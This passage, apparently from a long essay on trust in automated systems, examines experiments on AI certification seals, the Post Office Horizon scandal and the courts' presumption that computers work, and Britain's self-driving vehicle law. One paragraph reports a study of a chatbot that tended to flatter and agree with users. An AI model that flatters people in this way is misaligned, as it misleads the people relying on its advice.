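Neither the certificate nor the proof detectably affected trust in FinBot, and the small differences were toward less trust. Ratings of mistrust and dependability hardly changed either. Only people's ratings of their own understanding of the adviser rose, from 2.95 out of 5 without assurance to 3.30 with the proof. The materials didn't explain the proof at any length, so people who saw it may have felt better informed without knowing much more.

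Tausch and colleagues take the investments as a hint that the proof affected behaviour, perhaps unconsciously, even though it didn't affect stated trust. The evidence is weak because individual sums varied so much (the standard deviation was about €31,000). The average investments for the proven and the unassured FinBot differed by €4,300, with a margin of error of roughly ±€7,600. The medians differed by more, €15,000, but people favoured round sums such as €50,000 and €80,000, so a few changed answers could make a median jump.

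The experimenters next told half the participants that the adviser had made 10 per cent a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3 per cent a year. At those rates, €50,000 grows to about €80,500 or shrinks to about €42,900. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after the gain than after the loss, a very large effect.

A reaction of that size is hard to justify. Suppose that 80 per cent of robo-advisers are sound, that sound ones make money in 60 per cent of five-year periods, and that unsound ones do so in 50 per cent. A gain should then raise the probability that an adviser is sound from 0.80 to only 0.83, and a loss should lower it to 0.76. The reaction is partly understandable, because the text attributed the result to the investment strategy as well as the state of the market. Even so, participants inferred far more from one result than it supported, and apparently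 nothing from the certificate. Lee and Moray's operators, by contrast, had dozens of trials to learn from.

### Actual and perceived trustworthiness

Tausch and colleagues use a 2025 model by Schlicker and colleagues to explain why good evidence can fail to produce trust. The model distinguishes how well a system's real characteristics meet a particular person's standards (its actual trustworthiness) from that person's estimate of how well they do (its perceived trustworthiness). People have to infer this estimate from cues such as an accuracy figure, a seal or a past result.

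The model adapts the psychologist David Funder's account of how people judge one another's personalities. A cue leads to an accurate judgement only if it is relevant to the quality being judged and available to the person, who must then notice it and use it properly. FinBot's certificate was available, and the experimenters tried to make it relevant, but they couldn't control whether participants noticed it or how they interpreted it. Some may have relied on their trust in the bank instead.

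Because actual trustworthiness depends on the person's standards, one system can deserve different levels of trust from different people. The proof about risk preferences should matter a good deal to a cautious investor and very little to someone who only wants high returns. An assurer must choose one set of standards for everyone, so even a rigorous seal can be a poor cue for someone with different standards.

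### Labels that raised trust

Other experiments found that labels increase trust. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 in Switzerland about the Digital Trust Label, developed by a Swiss foundation. An auditor awards the label based on 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users.

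Survey participants picked one low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis. They rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, read about the label, and then rated the systems again as if they had earned it. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the systems rose by 8 and 5 points, respectively.

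Scharowski and colleagues report standardised effects of 0.27 to 0.51, which they call small to medium. These figures match the average gain divided by how much the gains varied from person to person. Dividing instead by how much people's first ratings varied, which is closer to what a study comparing separate groups would do, gives effects of 0.18 to 0.30. No group rated the systems twice without reading about the label in between. People asked the same question before and after learning about a label can easily guess what the researchers expect.

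De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by showing the label to some people and not to others. Participants imagined applying for a job at a company where an AI system decides who gets an interview. In the first study, of 128 people, those who saw a label for "trustworthy AI" rated the system's competence about 1 point higher on a seven-point scale. In the second, of 232 people, the same label raised the competence rating by 2.1 points, and a version that also listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised it by 2.6.

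The same label had twice the effect in the second study, which is odd because the system and recruitment method were also the same. Both studies recruited people through social media and direct messages, and most participants were young and lived in Germany. The third study is more informative because it used 846 people chosen to resemble the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. In this study, the longer label raised trust in the system's competence from 4.3 to 5.1, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and intention to use the system from 3.4 to 4.0.

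### Why the results differ

The experimenters described their seals very differently. Tausch and colleagues told participants that the TÜV certificate "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly", and that the proof didn't ensure appropriate working processes. Participants who took this warning seriously had good reason to leave their trust unchanged, so the absence of an effect may partly reflect careful reading. De Almeida and colleagues told participants in their third study that a panel of experts had verified that the system met criteria for trustworthy AI, and then asked how trustworthy it seemed, which is close to asking whether they believed what they had just read.

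What the comparison group reads also matters. Tausch and colleagues' first group read nothing about assurance. In de Almeida and colleagues' third study, the comparison group read that some AI systems have a label for trustworthiness and that this one "has not received a certification label". This probably made the unlabelled system look worse and so widened the gap. It can't explain the even larger gains in their second study, where the comparison group simply saw no label.

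The effect of a seal may also depend on who issues it. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online study in which seals generally had no effect on trust in AI systems, but people who trusted the institution behind a seal trusted the system more. Seals could therefore have raised trust among some participants even though the average effect was close to zero. However, participants' trust in the institution predated the study, and people who readily trust institutions may also readily trust AI. Participants in the same research most wanted seals for formal verification, which they also understood least.

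Other studies also suggest that the issuer affects trust. For *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues interviewed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, and found that the labelling authority's credibility was among the strongest influences on their trust. MLO's *Factors influencing public confidence in AI-driven healthcare* (2026) describes a survey of 3,000 American adults in which approval by the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical products, increased trust in medical AI.

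A well-known issuer isn't enough. TÜV is a household name in Germany, but its certificate didn't help FinBot. People are also poor judges of which seals they know. In *Britain's trust problem*, a survey of 1,560 British adults by the company Amtivo, 32 per cent thought they recognised at least one of three trust marks that Amtivo had made up. Some 72 per cent had never checked whether a trust mark was genuine or didn't know how to.

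A seal can do harm if people doubt its issuer. Lins, Greulich and colleagues (2024), in *Why So Skeptical?*, studied the seals that websites display to reassure customers. In their experiment with 757 people, those who found a seal unreliable or its issuer not credible became sceptical of the seal. Sceptical people felt that the website was trying to manipulate them, mistrusted it and felt less protected. There are some grounds for this scepticism, since American regulators fined TRUSTe, a well-known issuer of privacy seals, $200,000 for letting more than 1,000 websites show its seal without adequate checks. Lins and colleagues add that earlier research often used reputable seals and presented them favourably, which would tend to produce positive results.

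The other experiments don't fit well with Wischnewski and colleagues' suggestion that seals stop helping once people already trust a system enough, a "tipping point" idea that comes from research on web seals. Trust in the unassured FinBot was near the middle of the scale, so assurance had plenty of room to raise it but didn't. Scharowski and colleagues' participants already trusted the low-stakes systems at 67 out of 100, and the label still added more than 6 points.

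Studies disagree on whether certification labels raise trust more when the stakes are higher. Scharowski and colleagues found larger increases in trust for high-stakes systems, but trust in those systems also started lower. De Almeida and colleagues randomly assigned people to high or low stakes and found that the label worked about equally well in both. Random assignment makes their result the better evidence, though nobody in either study stood to lose a job or receive a wrong diagnosis. Jacovi and colleagues would doubt that such ratings measure trust at all, since the participants weren't vulnerable.

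Trust ratings can also be a poor guide to behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people used a chatbot that tended to flatter and agree with them. A label warning them of this lowered their trust in its performance by 0.11 standard deviations and their moral trust in it by 0.18, but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. If approving labels work the same way, some of the gains in stated trust found in other studies would make little difference to what people do. De Almeida and colleagues found that intentions to use a system rose, but their participants had no system to use.

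### Testing with good and bad systems

FinBot and MyJob were fictional, so the experimenters couldn't vary their actual quality. Even the most positive results therefore show only that a seal can persuade people to trust a system, and a counterfeit seal with the same wording would have worked just as well. Trust is warranted only if it would change with the system's trustworthiness. An experiment can't establish this if it keeps trustworthiness fixed or has no real system. In a doctoral dissertation that includes the Swiss work, Scharowski presents labels as a way to increase warranted trust, which is more than the survey can support.

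One experiment did vary the system's reliability. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the AI consulting company OwnYourAI, describes 644 people who used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, people trusted a certified system more than an uncertified one (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant towards it. After they had used it, its reliability mattered most, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect on trust. When a certified system performed badly, it disappointed people more than an uncertified one did, which reduced their trust. The certificate also made people more likely to follow correct advice from an unreliable system. These findings are second-hand, so they deserve some caution.

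The experimenters attached the certificate to both reliable and unreliable systems, so it didn't indicate which were reliable. People gave it some weight at first but corrected themselves with experience. This is encouraging for people who can see a system's mistakes, as Lee and See's operators could, but Leila can't learn this way from a single refusal by her bank.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) compared lay people's estimates of the accuracy of an AI system for detecting skin cancer with established measures of how well such a system performs. Researchers could repeat the study and show a seal to half the participants to test whether it brings their estimates closer to the measured accuracy, which would be more useful to know than whether it raises them.

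### How much a seal can tell anyone

As the certificates in Leila's neighbourhood showed, a seal is worth less when the assurer lets through many bad systems. It also matters how many good systems there are to begin with. Suppose that 80 per cent of the systems on a market are sound, and that an assurer gives its seal to 90 per cent of the sound ones and 30 per cent of the unsound ones. The probability that a sealed system is sound is then

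$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3} \approx 0.92$$

| Share of all systems that are sound | Probability that a sealed system is sound | Probability that an unsealed system is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.13 |

The assurer is equally careful in both markets, but its seal justifies much less trust where only half the systems are sound. It should raise trust more there, though, by 25 points rather than 12. If the assurer gave its seal to 90 per cent of the unsound systems as well, the seal should not raise trust at all. None of the experiments on FinBot and MyJob told participants how many unsound systems the assurer approves, so we cannot tell whether their trust rose by the right amount.

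In de Almeida and colleagues' third study, participants also rated a second system, which had no label. Those who had been shown a labelled system trusted the second system's competence less than other participants did (3.9 against 4.2) and were less willing to use it. De Almeida and colleagues call this a negative spillover, but it may be a sensible inference, given the last column of the table. If every developer applies for the seal, an unsealed system has probably failed the test, and the probability that it is sound falls from 0.80 to 0.36. If only half of developers apply, regardless of how good their systems are, the probability falls only to 0.72. Users who see no seal usually can't tell which case applies, and a small developer who can't afford an audit may lose customers without having failed the test.

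A seal also has poor resolution. In a market of 800 sound systems and 200 unsound ones, the assurer seals 720 of the sound systems and 60 of the unsound ones. A user who rates their trust in every sealed system at 92 out of 100 is right on average but can't tell which 60 are unsound.

This limits the warranted trust that even an ideal experiment could find. Without seals, people who knew the market would trust every system at 80, sound or not. With seals, if people used them perfectly, average trust would be about 87 for the sound systems and 53 for the unsound ones. That 34-point difference is a real improvement on the zero difference without seals, but far short of 100. Graded labels might do better, but only if the assurer can tell the grades apart. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer showed people smart fridges and voice assistants with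 a label like a traffic light, running from low to high trustworthiness.

People also read more into a seal than the assurer checked, so their trust has poor functional specificity. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor of a seal that covered online shops' business and security practices. Shoppers took it as a sign that the products were good. In Scharowski and colleagues' interviews, 11 of the 12 participants said that the label's security criteria covered what they had in mind, but only 2 said the same about "fair user interaction". Some wanted to know how often the AI was right, which the label doesn't report, and worried that a label without this information could lead to blind trust.

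Temporal specificity may be the worst problem, because a seal looks the same on the day it expires as on the day the assurer issued it. The Digital Trust Label lasts for three years, with two audits. Suppose a seal in the first market has the same terms, with audits at the end of the first and second years. Each month, 2 per cent of the sound systems become unsound, perhaps because of an update or a change in the people who use them, and no unsound system recovers. The probability that a sealed system is sound drops from 0.92 to 0.72 over the first year. An audit as accurate as the original test, and independent of it, raises the probability to 0.89 among the systems that keep their seals. It then falls to 0.70 before the second audit. A user who still trusts the seal at 0.92 overtrusts these systems by about 20 points just before each audit.

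More frequent audits would help, but their timing matters too. OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* summarises interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users about certification. The lay users preferred annual checks, while the experts wanted a check with every update. The experts' preference makes more sense if systems get worse mainly because of updates, since a developer who releases a bad update the day after an annual check can display the seal for almost another year.

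## The Post Office Horizon system

Horizon is the till and accounting system that the British Post Office, a state-owned company, began installing in its branches in 1999. Fujitsu supplied and ran it. Self-employed sub-postmasters run most of the branches. Unlike a loan applicant or a hospital patient, they worked with the system every day and could see when its figures looked wrong. The Post Office trusted Horizon's figures over their word, and courts convicted hundreds of them of crimes such as theft and false accounting.

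### False shortfalls

At the end of each accounting period, a sub-postmaster counted the cash in the branch and compared it with Horizon's figure for what should be there:

$$\text{shortfall} = \text{cash that Horizon expects} - \text{cash counted}$$

A shortfall appears if somebody steals from the till, a clerk hands out too much change, or the software records cash that never arrived. The cash count alone can't show which happened.

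In 2015 a sub-postmistress from Dalmellington, in Scotland, was booking £8,000 in cash into a small outreach branch. The screen didn't clear, so she kept pressing Enter, and Horizon recorded the same £8,000 four times. Its records now showed £32,000, which left her £24,000 short although no money was missing. *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019), an appendix to the High Court judgment on Horizon, describes this fault and many others, with the years in which branches experienced them. In another, a transfer entered on one counter didn't appear on a second counter in the same branch, so staff could easily enter it twice.

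Sub-postmasters could find some mistakes by printing reports from their own counters and checking them against receipts. But they couldn't see Fujitsu's log of known errors, the central records or the accounts of other branches, and Horizon didn't alert them to bugs. Computer experts for both sides in the High Court case agreed that some causes of a shortfall could be impossible to identify from the information a sub-postmaster had. Fujitsu's staff could also change a branch's data remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing, which the Post Office denied for years.

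In Lee and See's feedback loop, an operator who sees a fault trusts the machine less and may take over by hand. Sub-postmasters could not take over from Horizon, and for most of the time it was in use they could not record a dispute on the system either. They could pay a shortfall or accept it as a debt to the Post Office, and then call a helpline to dispute it.

### Prosecutions and the burden of proof

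The public inquiry counted around 1,000 people convicted between 1999 and 2015 in prosecutions that relied on Horizon, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* puts the figure at more than 700. Lower totals generally exclude cases brought by public prosecutors rather than by the Post Office itself. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute, an unprecedented step.

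The Post Office could prosecute sub-postmasters itself because English law allows private prosecutions. The same organisation claimed the missing money, investigated the sub-postmaster and decided whether to prosecute. This arrangement had none of the institutionalised distrust that Laux recommends.

It also benefited from the presumption, in criminal cases in England and Wales, that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) traces this presumption to an older rule about mechanical instruments, and explains that for a time the law instead required the party relying on a computer's records to justify their use. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, the records were allowed as evidence only if that party showed that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made them inaccurate, and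 that the computer had been operating properly or any fault hadn't affected them.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section, after a consultation in which the Post Office had argued for repeal. Parliament repealed it in 1999, and the repeal took effect in 2000, the year prosecutions based on Horizon began.

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts presume software worked correctly unless the defence can show that it may not have, in which case the prosecution must prove that it did. To show this, a sub-postmaster needed evidence of a fault, which was in Fujitsu's error log. Without it, a defendant could point only to an unexplained shortfall, which the prosecution also used as evidence of theft.

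Judges could be dismissive of people who challenged the computer evidence. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who has campaigned for the victims, described an example to the House of Lords in a speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026). June Tooby, a sub-postmistress from County Durham who used an earlier system called Capture, represented herself and told the court why she thought the computer was wrong. Beamish said the judge would not consider this possibility.

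How much the 1999 repeal contributed is open to dispute. Green suggests that the prosecutions might have gone differently under section 69, but that section was not hard to satisfy. In 1993 the House of Lords held in *R v Shephard* that a store detective familiar with a shop's tills could testify that they were working. Fujitsu employees would probably have said the same of Horizon, since several gave evidence in its favour.

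Prosecutors also had a duty to disclose anything that might undermine their case. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021 largely because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems. If the Post Office had met that duty, many defendants could have rebutted the presumption. But the repeal made the failure easier to hide, because a prosecutor who has to prove that a system works must at least ask somebody about its faults.

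### What the Post Office and Fujitsu knew

About 550 claimants, led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates, sued the Post Office in the first case to examine Horizon thoroughly. The High Court (2019) concluded that bugs could create false shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so many times. Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020) summarises the court's findings that Horizon was "not remotely robust" from 2000 to 2010, slightly more robust after that, and more robust from 2017.

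The Post Office's lawyers read the draft judgment in much the same way. In their *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019), published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, they wrote that the Post Office had lost "on virtually every point", except that the judge accepted that the current version of Horizon was relatively robust. This exception matters to anyone who relies on Horizon today, but it did not help people convicted on the records of earlier versions. Trust in the system needs to be specific to a period, since we can infer little about the 2005 software from a verdict on the 2019 version.

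Evidence before the High Court showed that staff at both Fujitsu and the Post Office knew about the faults. In 2006 a Fujitsu support specialist wrote that the fault between counters had existed for years and affected several sites most weeks. In 2010 staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office discussed a bug that made shortfalls vanish from the branch's screen while they remained in the central accounts. According to a note of their discussion, telling branches about the bug risked reducing their confidence in Horizon and leading them to use the bug to dispute other shortfalls.

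At trial, the Post Office had to explain away internal documents that described Horizon's shortcomings. The judge compared its position to maintaining that the earth is flat. He also referred the matter of Fujitsu employees' evidence in earlier cases to the Director of Public Prosecutions because he was worried about that evidence.

In July 2025, the public inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report, which covers the human impact and compensation. It found that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide and that there was a real possibility that 13 had killed themselves because of what happened to them. Williams also concluded that Post Office staff, some of them senior, "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors, as Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous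 impact on victims"* reports.

The first volume of the inquiry's report doesn't settle who "knew" and who "should have known". The inquiry has left its detailed findings on executives' knowledge, the prosecutions and the government's oversight to the rest of the report. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest date for the rest and described even that as unlikely. Police investigating possible crimes at the Post Office are waiting for these remaining findings before they recommend charges.

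### The evidence in a complaint

The Post Office's confidence had some basis, because Horizon handled the great majority of transactions correctly. At the 2019 trial, the Post Office's expert argued that Horizon processed so many transactions that a bug was very unlikely to have caused any one claimant's losses. The judge rightly rejected this argument.

Suppose that 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month, which makes 120,000 balances a year, and that Horizon gets 99.9 per cent of them right. The other 0.1 per cent are 120 false shortfalls. Suppose also that thieves cause 60 shortfalls in the same year, and leave aside honest mistakes at the counter. The probability that a given shortfall is false is

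$$\frac{120}{120+60} \approx 0.67$$

A system that is right 999 times in 1,000 can still cause most of the shortfalls that investigators see, because theft by sub-postmasters is also rare. Horizon's overall error rate is therefore not enough to judge an accused sub-postmaster. It has to be compared with how often sub-postmasters steal.

Complaints also affect the probability that a shortfall is false. If half of the 120 people with false shortfalls ring the helpline, but only a fifth of the 60 thieves do, the callers are 60 innocent people and 12 thieves. The probability that a caller's shortfall is false is then 60 in 72, or about 0.83. A complaint isn't conclusive, because thieves have a motive to blame the computer, but it is evidence unless thieves ring at the same rate as innocent people.

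Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, rang the helpline 91 times about his shortfalls in 2004, which a thief would seem to have had little reason to do. The Post Office sued him for the money. In 2007 the court found that Horizon had been working properly, and he was left with legal costs of about £321,000.

An institution may fail to learn from such reports because it lacks them, as when users give up complaining or the helpline doesn't record what they said. It may also discount them by treating each call as a user error or an excuse, or suppress them, an option considered in the 2010 note. The Post Office (2025) has admitted at least to discounting them, with its chair, Nigel Railton, saying that it "did not listen to postmasters".

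The operator model assumes that the person at the controls observes the system's performance. But each sub-postmaster using Horizon saw only the faults in one branch and could not tell a software bug from a dishonest assistant. The Post Office and Fujitsu could have compared hundreds of reports to look for a pattern, but they had little wish to find one. If an auditor had asked how well Horizon performed, the Post Office would have said it was robust. To learn otherwise, the auditor would have had to read the helpline's records or talk to sub-postmasters who had disputed a shortfall.

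### Changing the presumption

The government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. The Ministry of Justice suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud detector. The reform would exclude material that a device merely captures, such as text messages, photographs and emails. This distinction is not always clear, and the Ministry also excluded breathalyser readouts, although a breathalyser calculates its result from a sensor. That exclusion is easier to explain by the number of drink-driving cases the courts hear than by the distinction between generated and captured evidence.

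Some respondents wanted the level of scrutiny to vary instead. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics, proposed three tiers based on the type of system, with the burden of proof on the prosecution. CILEX, a professional body for lawyers, pointed out in *Use of Evidence Generated by Software in Criminal Proceedings* (2025) that people without training can't read computer code. It expected proving reliability to take less work as practice settled.

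Campaigners then tried to use the Victims and Courts Bill. In February 2026 the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69. The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that the presumption can be an enormous obstacle for defendants. But Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) records her objection that courts now hear computer evidence every day, including phone messages, GP medical records and criminal records from the police computer. She said that requiring prosecutors to prove each system reliable could bring the criminal courts "to a standstill". She saw a much better case for change where a conviction rests solely or mainly on computer evidence.

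Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, noted that a minister in the previous government and an earlier minister in the present one had made almost the same objection. In her view, it supports the opposite conclusion, because a mistaken presumption can do more harm as more cases depend on computers.

In March, Chakrabarti proposed a narrower text, which Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) sets out. Courts could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This answers most of the objection about delay, because defendants rarely dispute the contents of a text message. Some would challenge sound evidence to gain time, but a judge could dismiss a challenge without a reasonable basis.

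Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who has also campaigned for the sub-postmasters, cited the minister's own letter on practice abroad. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He said that criminal courts in these countries had not ground to a halt. The comparison weakens the prediction of a standstill, but it doesn't show how closely judges there examine software in practice.

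Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the minister indicated she would deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run criminal cases. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026). The Act therefore left the presumption in place, and defendants' protection depends on what the new rules require.

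In the same debate, Kidron asked how people could contest a computer's evidence without proper access to the system that produced it. Moving the burden of proof would help, but a prosecutor could still meet it with a confident statement from the supplier. A defendant in Castleton's position would also need the supplier's error log, the number of other users who had reported similar problems, and an expert to interpret them. Few sub-postmasters could afford an expert after paying their shortfalls.

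The first conviction based on the Capture system has reached the Court of Appeal, and in March 2026 the Post Office was opposing the appeal. According to Beamish in Hansard, the Post Office had said it held no information about Capture, so campaigners and former users pieced together how it worked and where it went wrong.

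## Britain's law on self-driving vehicles

The Post Office held sub-postmasters responsible for figures from a system they couldn't inspect. Someone at the wheel of a self-driving car could similarly be blamed for what the software did. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead lets that person stop watching the road and makes a company responsible for how the vehicle drives. Most of the Act is not yet in force, so ministers can't authorise any vehicle under it. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects the full scheme to start in the second half of 2027.

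### Who watches the road

Many cars have driver assistance that can steer within a lane and keep a set distance from the car in front. The driver must still watch the road and step in when the system makes a mistake. This job is much like that of Lee and See's operator, and it can lead to the same misuse.

Authorising a self-driving feature greatly changes its legal effect, though it may feel the same to use. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene at once. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is not criminally liable for how the vehicle drives while the feature is on. Some vehicles will be able to make whole journeys with nobody in charge, and a licensed operator must oversee those journeys.

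| | Driver assistance | Self-driving, with a user-in-charge | Self-driving, with nobody in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who watches the road | The driver | The vehicle | The vehicle |
| Who answers for how it drives | The driver | The authorised company | The authorised company |
| Who deals with problems on the way | The driver | The user, if the vehicle asks them to take over | The licensed operator |

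This division of responsibility works only if people know which kind of car they have. The Act therefore lets ministers reserve certain words and symbols for authorised vehicles, and a business that uses them to promote other vehicles to the public commits an offence. A second offence covers marketing likely to confuse people about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. Courts must assume that an unauthorised vehicle can't, so a manufacturer couldn't defend its advertisement by showing that the car drives well. Lee and See found that people often judge a machine by its category, and these rules would make the category a more reliable guide. In June 2026 the second offence was not yet in force, and the first was in force only for limited purposes.

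### From test to authorisation

The Secretary of State for Transport decides whether a vehicle passes the self-driving test. Its makers must have designed or adapted it to travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. Under the Act, a vehicle travels safely if it drives to "an acceptably safe standard", and legally if the risk of it breaking traffic law is acceptably low. The minister applies the test to particular places and conditions, so an authorisation might cover dual carriageways in daylight but not city streets. Most certification seals are less specific about what a product has been approved to do.

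Each authorised vehicle needs an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle still passes the test. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that the company will usually be the manufacturer or developer. It must be competent, of good repute and financially sound, and will appear on a public register. Operators of vehicles with nobody in charge must meet similar conditions, and must detect and respond to problems during the journey.

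### A collision and its consequences

Suppose Grace's car has an authorised feature for main roads. One evening she switches it on and starts reading. The car fails to recognise Daniel, who is crossing the road in front of a low sun, and seriously injures him. After the developer released an update three weeks earlier, its engineers had noticed that the feature had become worse at detecting people against the light. They told their managers, who didn't report it.

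Grace was reading at the wheel, but she isn't guilty of careless or dangerous driving, because the car was driving itself. If it had only had driver assistance, she would very likely have committed a crime by reading.

An insurer compensates Daniel first, so he doesn't have to win a case about the software before he is paid. Lewis Silkin's *Green light for self driving cars* (2024) explains that insurers pay victims under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, and then recover the money from whoever is liable, in this case probably the developer.

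The minister must have arrangements for identifying incidents like this and finding their causes. The Act allows regulations that make the police and highway authorities report them, so the developer need not be the only source of information. The minister can demand documents, require the developer's staff to answer questions and seek a warrant to search its premises. Depending on the findings, the minister can order the developer to prevent a repeat or compensate road users, fine it, or restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The minister can also suspend the authorisation temporarily on suspicion alone while investigating.

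A restriction, which might bar the feature from operating when the sun is low, would apply to every car of that type at once. The rules must also make people less likely to keep using a feature without knowing it has been suspended. If Grace couldn't reasonably have known about a suspension, she would keep her immunity. Nadia had no such protection if she never heard that her app had lost its certificate.

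A company commits an offence if it fails to give the minister safety information that the rules require, or if it gives false or misleading information. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. It rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed an increased risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. Regulations may require the company to nominate an individual responsible for the information. If the company commits the offence, that individual is also guilty unless they can prove that they took all reasonable precautions to prevent it. Senior managers who consented to the offence are guilty too.

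A duty like this would have helped the sub-postmasters, since the evidence they needed was in Fujitsu's error log. But the offence of withholding information applies only where a regulation or a specific demand from the minister requires the company to provide it. Regulations will determine what companies must report unprompted. If the regulations cover only collisions, the developer could perhaps, without committing this offence, have withheld what it knew about the low sun until its car hit Daniel.

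A statutory inspector can also investigate the collision to find its cause without assigning blame, much as air and rail accident inspectors do. The inspector can interview witnesses before the police do. The government calls these investigations independent, but the inspectors will be civil servants appointed by the same minister who authorises the vehicles. If the minister authorised a feature too readily, an inspector would have to criticise their own department, which is the kind of arrangement Laux warns against.

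### What the person still has to do

According to a briefing by the road safety body PACTS (2024), the user-in-charge remains responsible for roadworthiness, maintenance and taking back control when the vehicle signals for it. Grace commits an offence if she switches the feature on when it would be obvious to a careful user that the car is in a dangerous state, for example with mud covering its sensors. She also can't be drunk, because her immunity covers how the car drives and not her own condition.

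Requests to take over, which the Act calls transition demands, are the hardest part of the scheme to get right. The user must be able to notice the request and have enough time to prepare, while the car keeps driving safely. When the time runs out, the car must give a second alert, and it must deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act* notes that the user generally loses their immunity once the time has run out.

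Suppose the car's log records a request for Grace to take over within ten seconds, and a collision with Daniel five seconds after that period ended. Grace insists there was no request. To rely on her immunity in a criminal court, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that no takeover period had ended. The evidence is in a log that the developer may control, and the developer benefits if it shows that she was responsible. A criminal court in England and Wales would also start by presuming that the computer was working properly, as courts did with Horizon.

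Grace has another defence. She keeps her immunity if the collision happened because the car failed to deal safely with her lack of response. She only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. But even for that she needs the car's data, and the Act gives the minister, not her, the powers to demand it. A rule giving users the log automatically after a serious collision would help.

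The government's draft safety principles do not cover takeover, when a person resumes driving from the vehicle. The Department for Transport's consultation on the draft, *Automated vehicles* (2026), states that the principles concern whether a vehicle can drive itself, and that other rules will cover takeover. This is reasonable as long as those rules are demanding, because someone who has been reading for half an hour, as the law allows, may need much longer to understand a junction than a driver who has been watching the road.

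Grace also decides whether to use the feature, while a passenger in a vehicle with nobody in charge can only choose whether to get in.

### How safe is safe enough

Ministers must prepare a statement of principles explaining how they will judge safety, and can't authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved the statement. The Act requires the principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. The draft has ten principles, including obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and behaving predictably. It sets the safety standard at the lowest level the Act allows, equal to careful and competent drivers. The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026.

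Some people who responded to an earlier call for evidence thought this standard too low for a machine, and participants in public workshops found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. It asks for more than it seems to, however. Suppose that careful drivers account for 90 per cent of all miles, and that drunk, tired and distracted drivers account for the rest and crash ten times as often per mile. The average crash rate, as a multiple of the careful drivers' rate, is then

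$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.9$$

A vehicle that crashed 40 per cent less often than average would still crash 1.14 times as often as a careful driver, so it would fail. It would need to crash about 47 per cent less often than average to pass.

The Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies whose review led to the Act, considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. The department reports that the people the Commissions consulted wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about anything more specific. The Commissions therefore recommended that the law require the minister to choose and publish a standard. This is a fair answer to the criticism of vagueness, because how much risk to accept is a political question, but the draft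 adds little precision to the wording of the Act.

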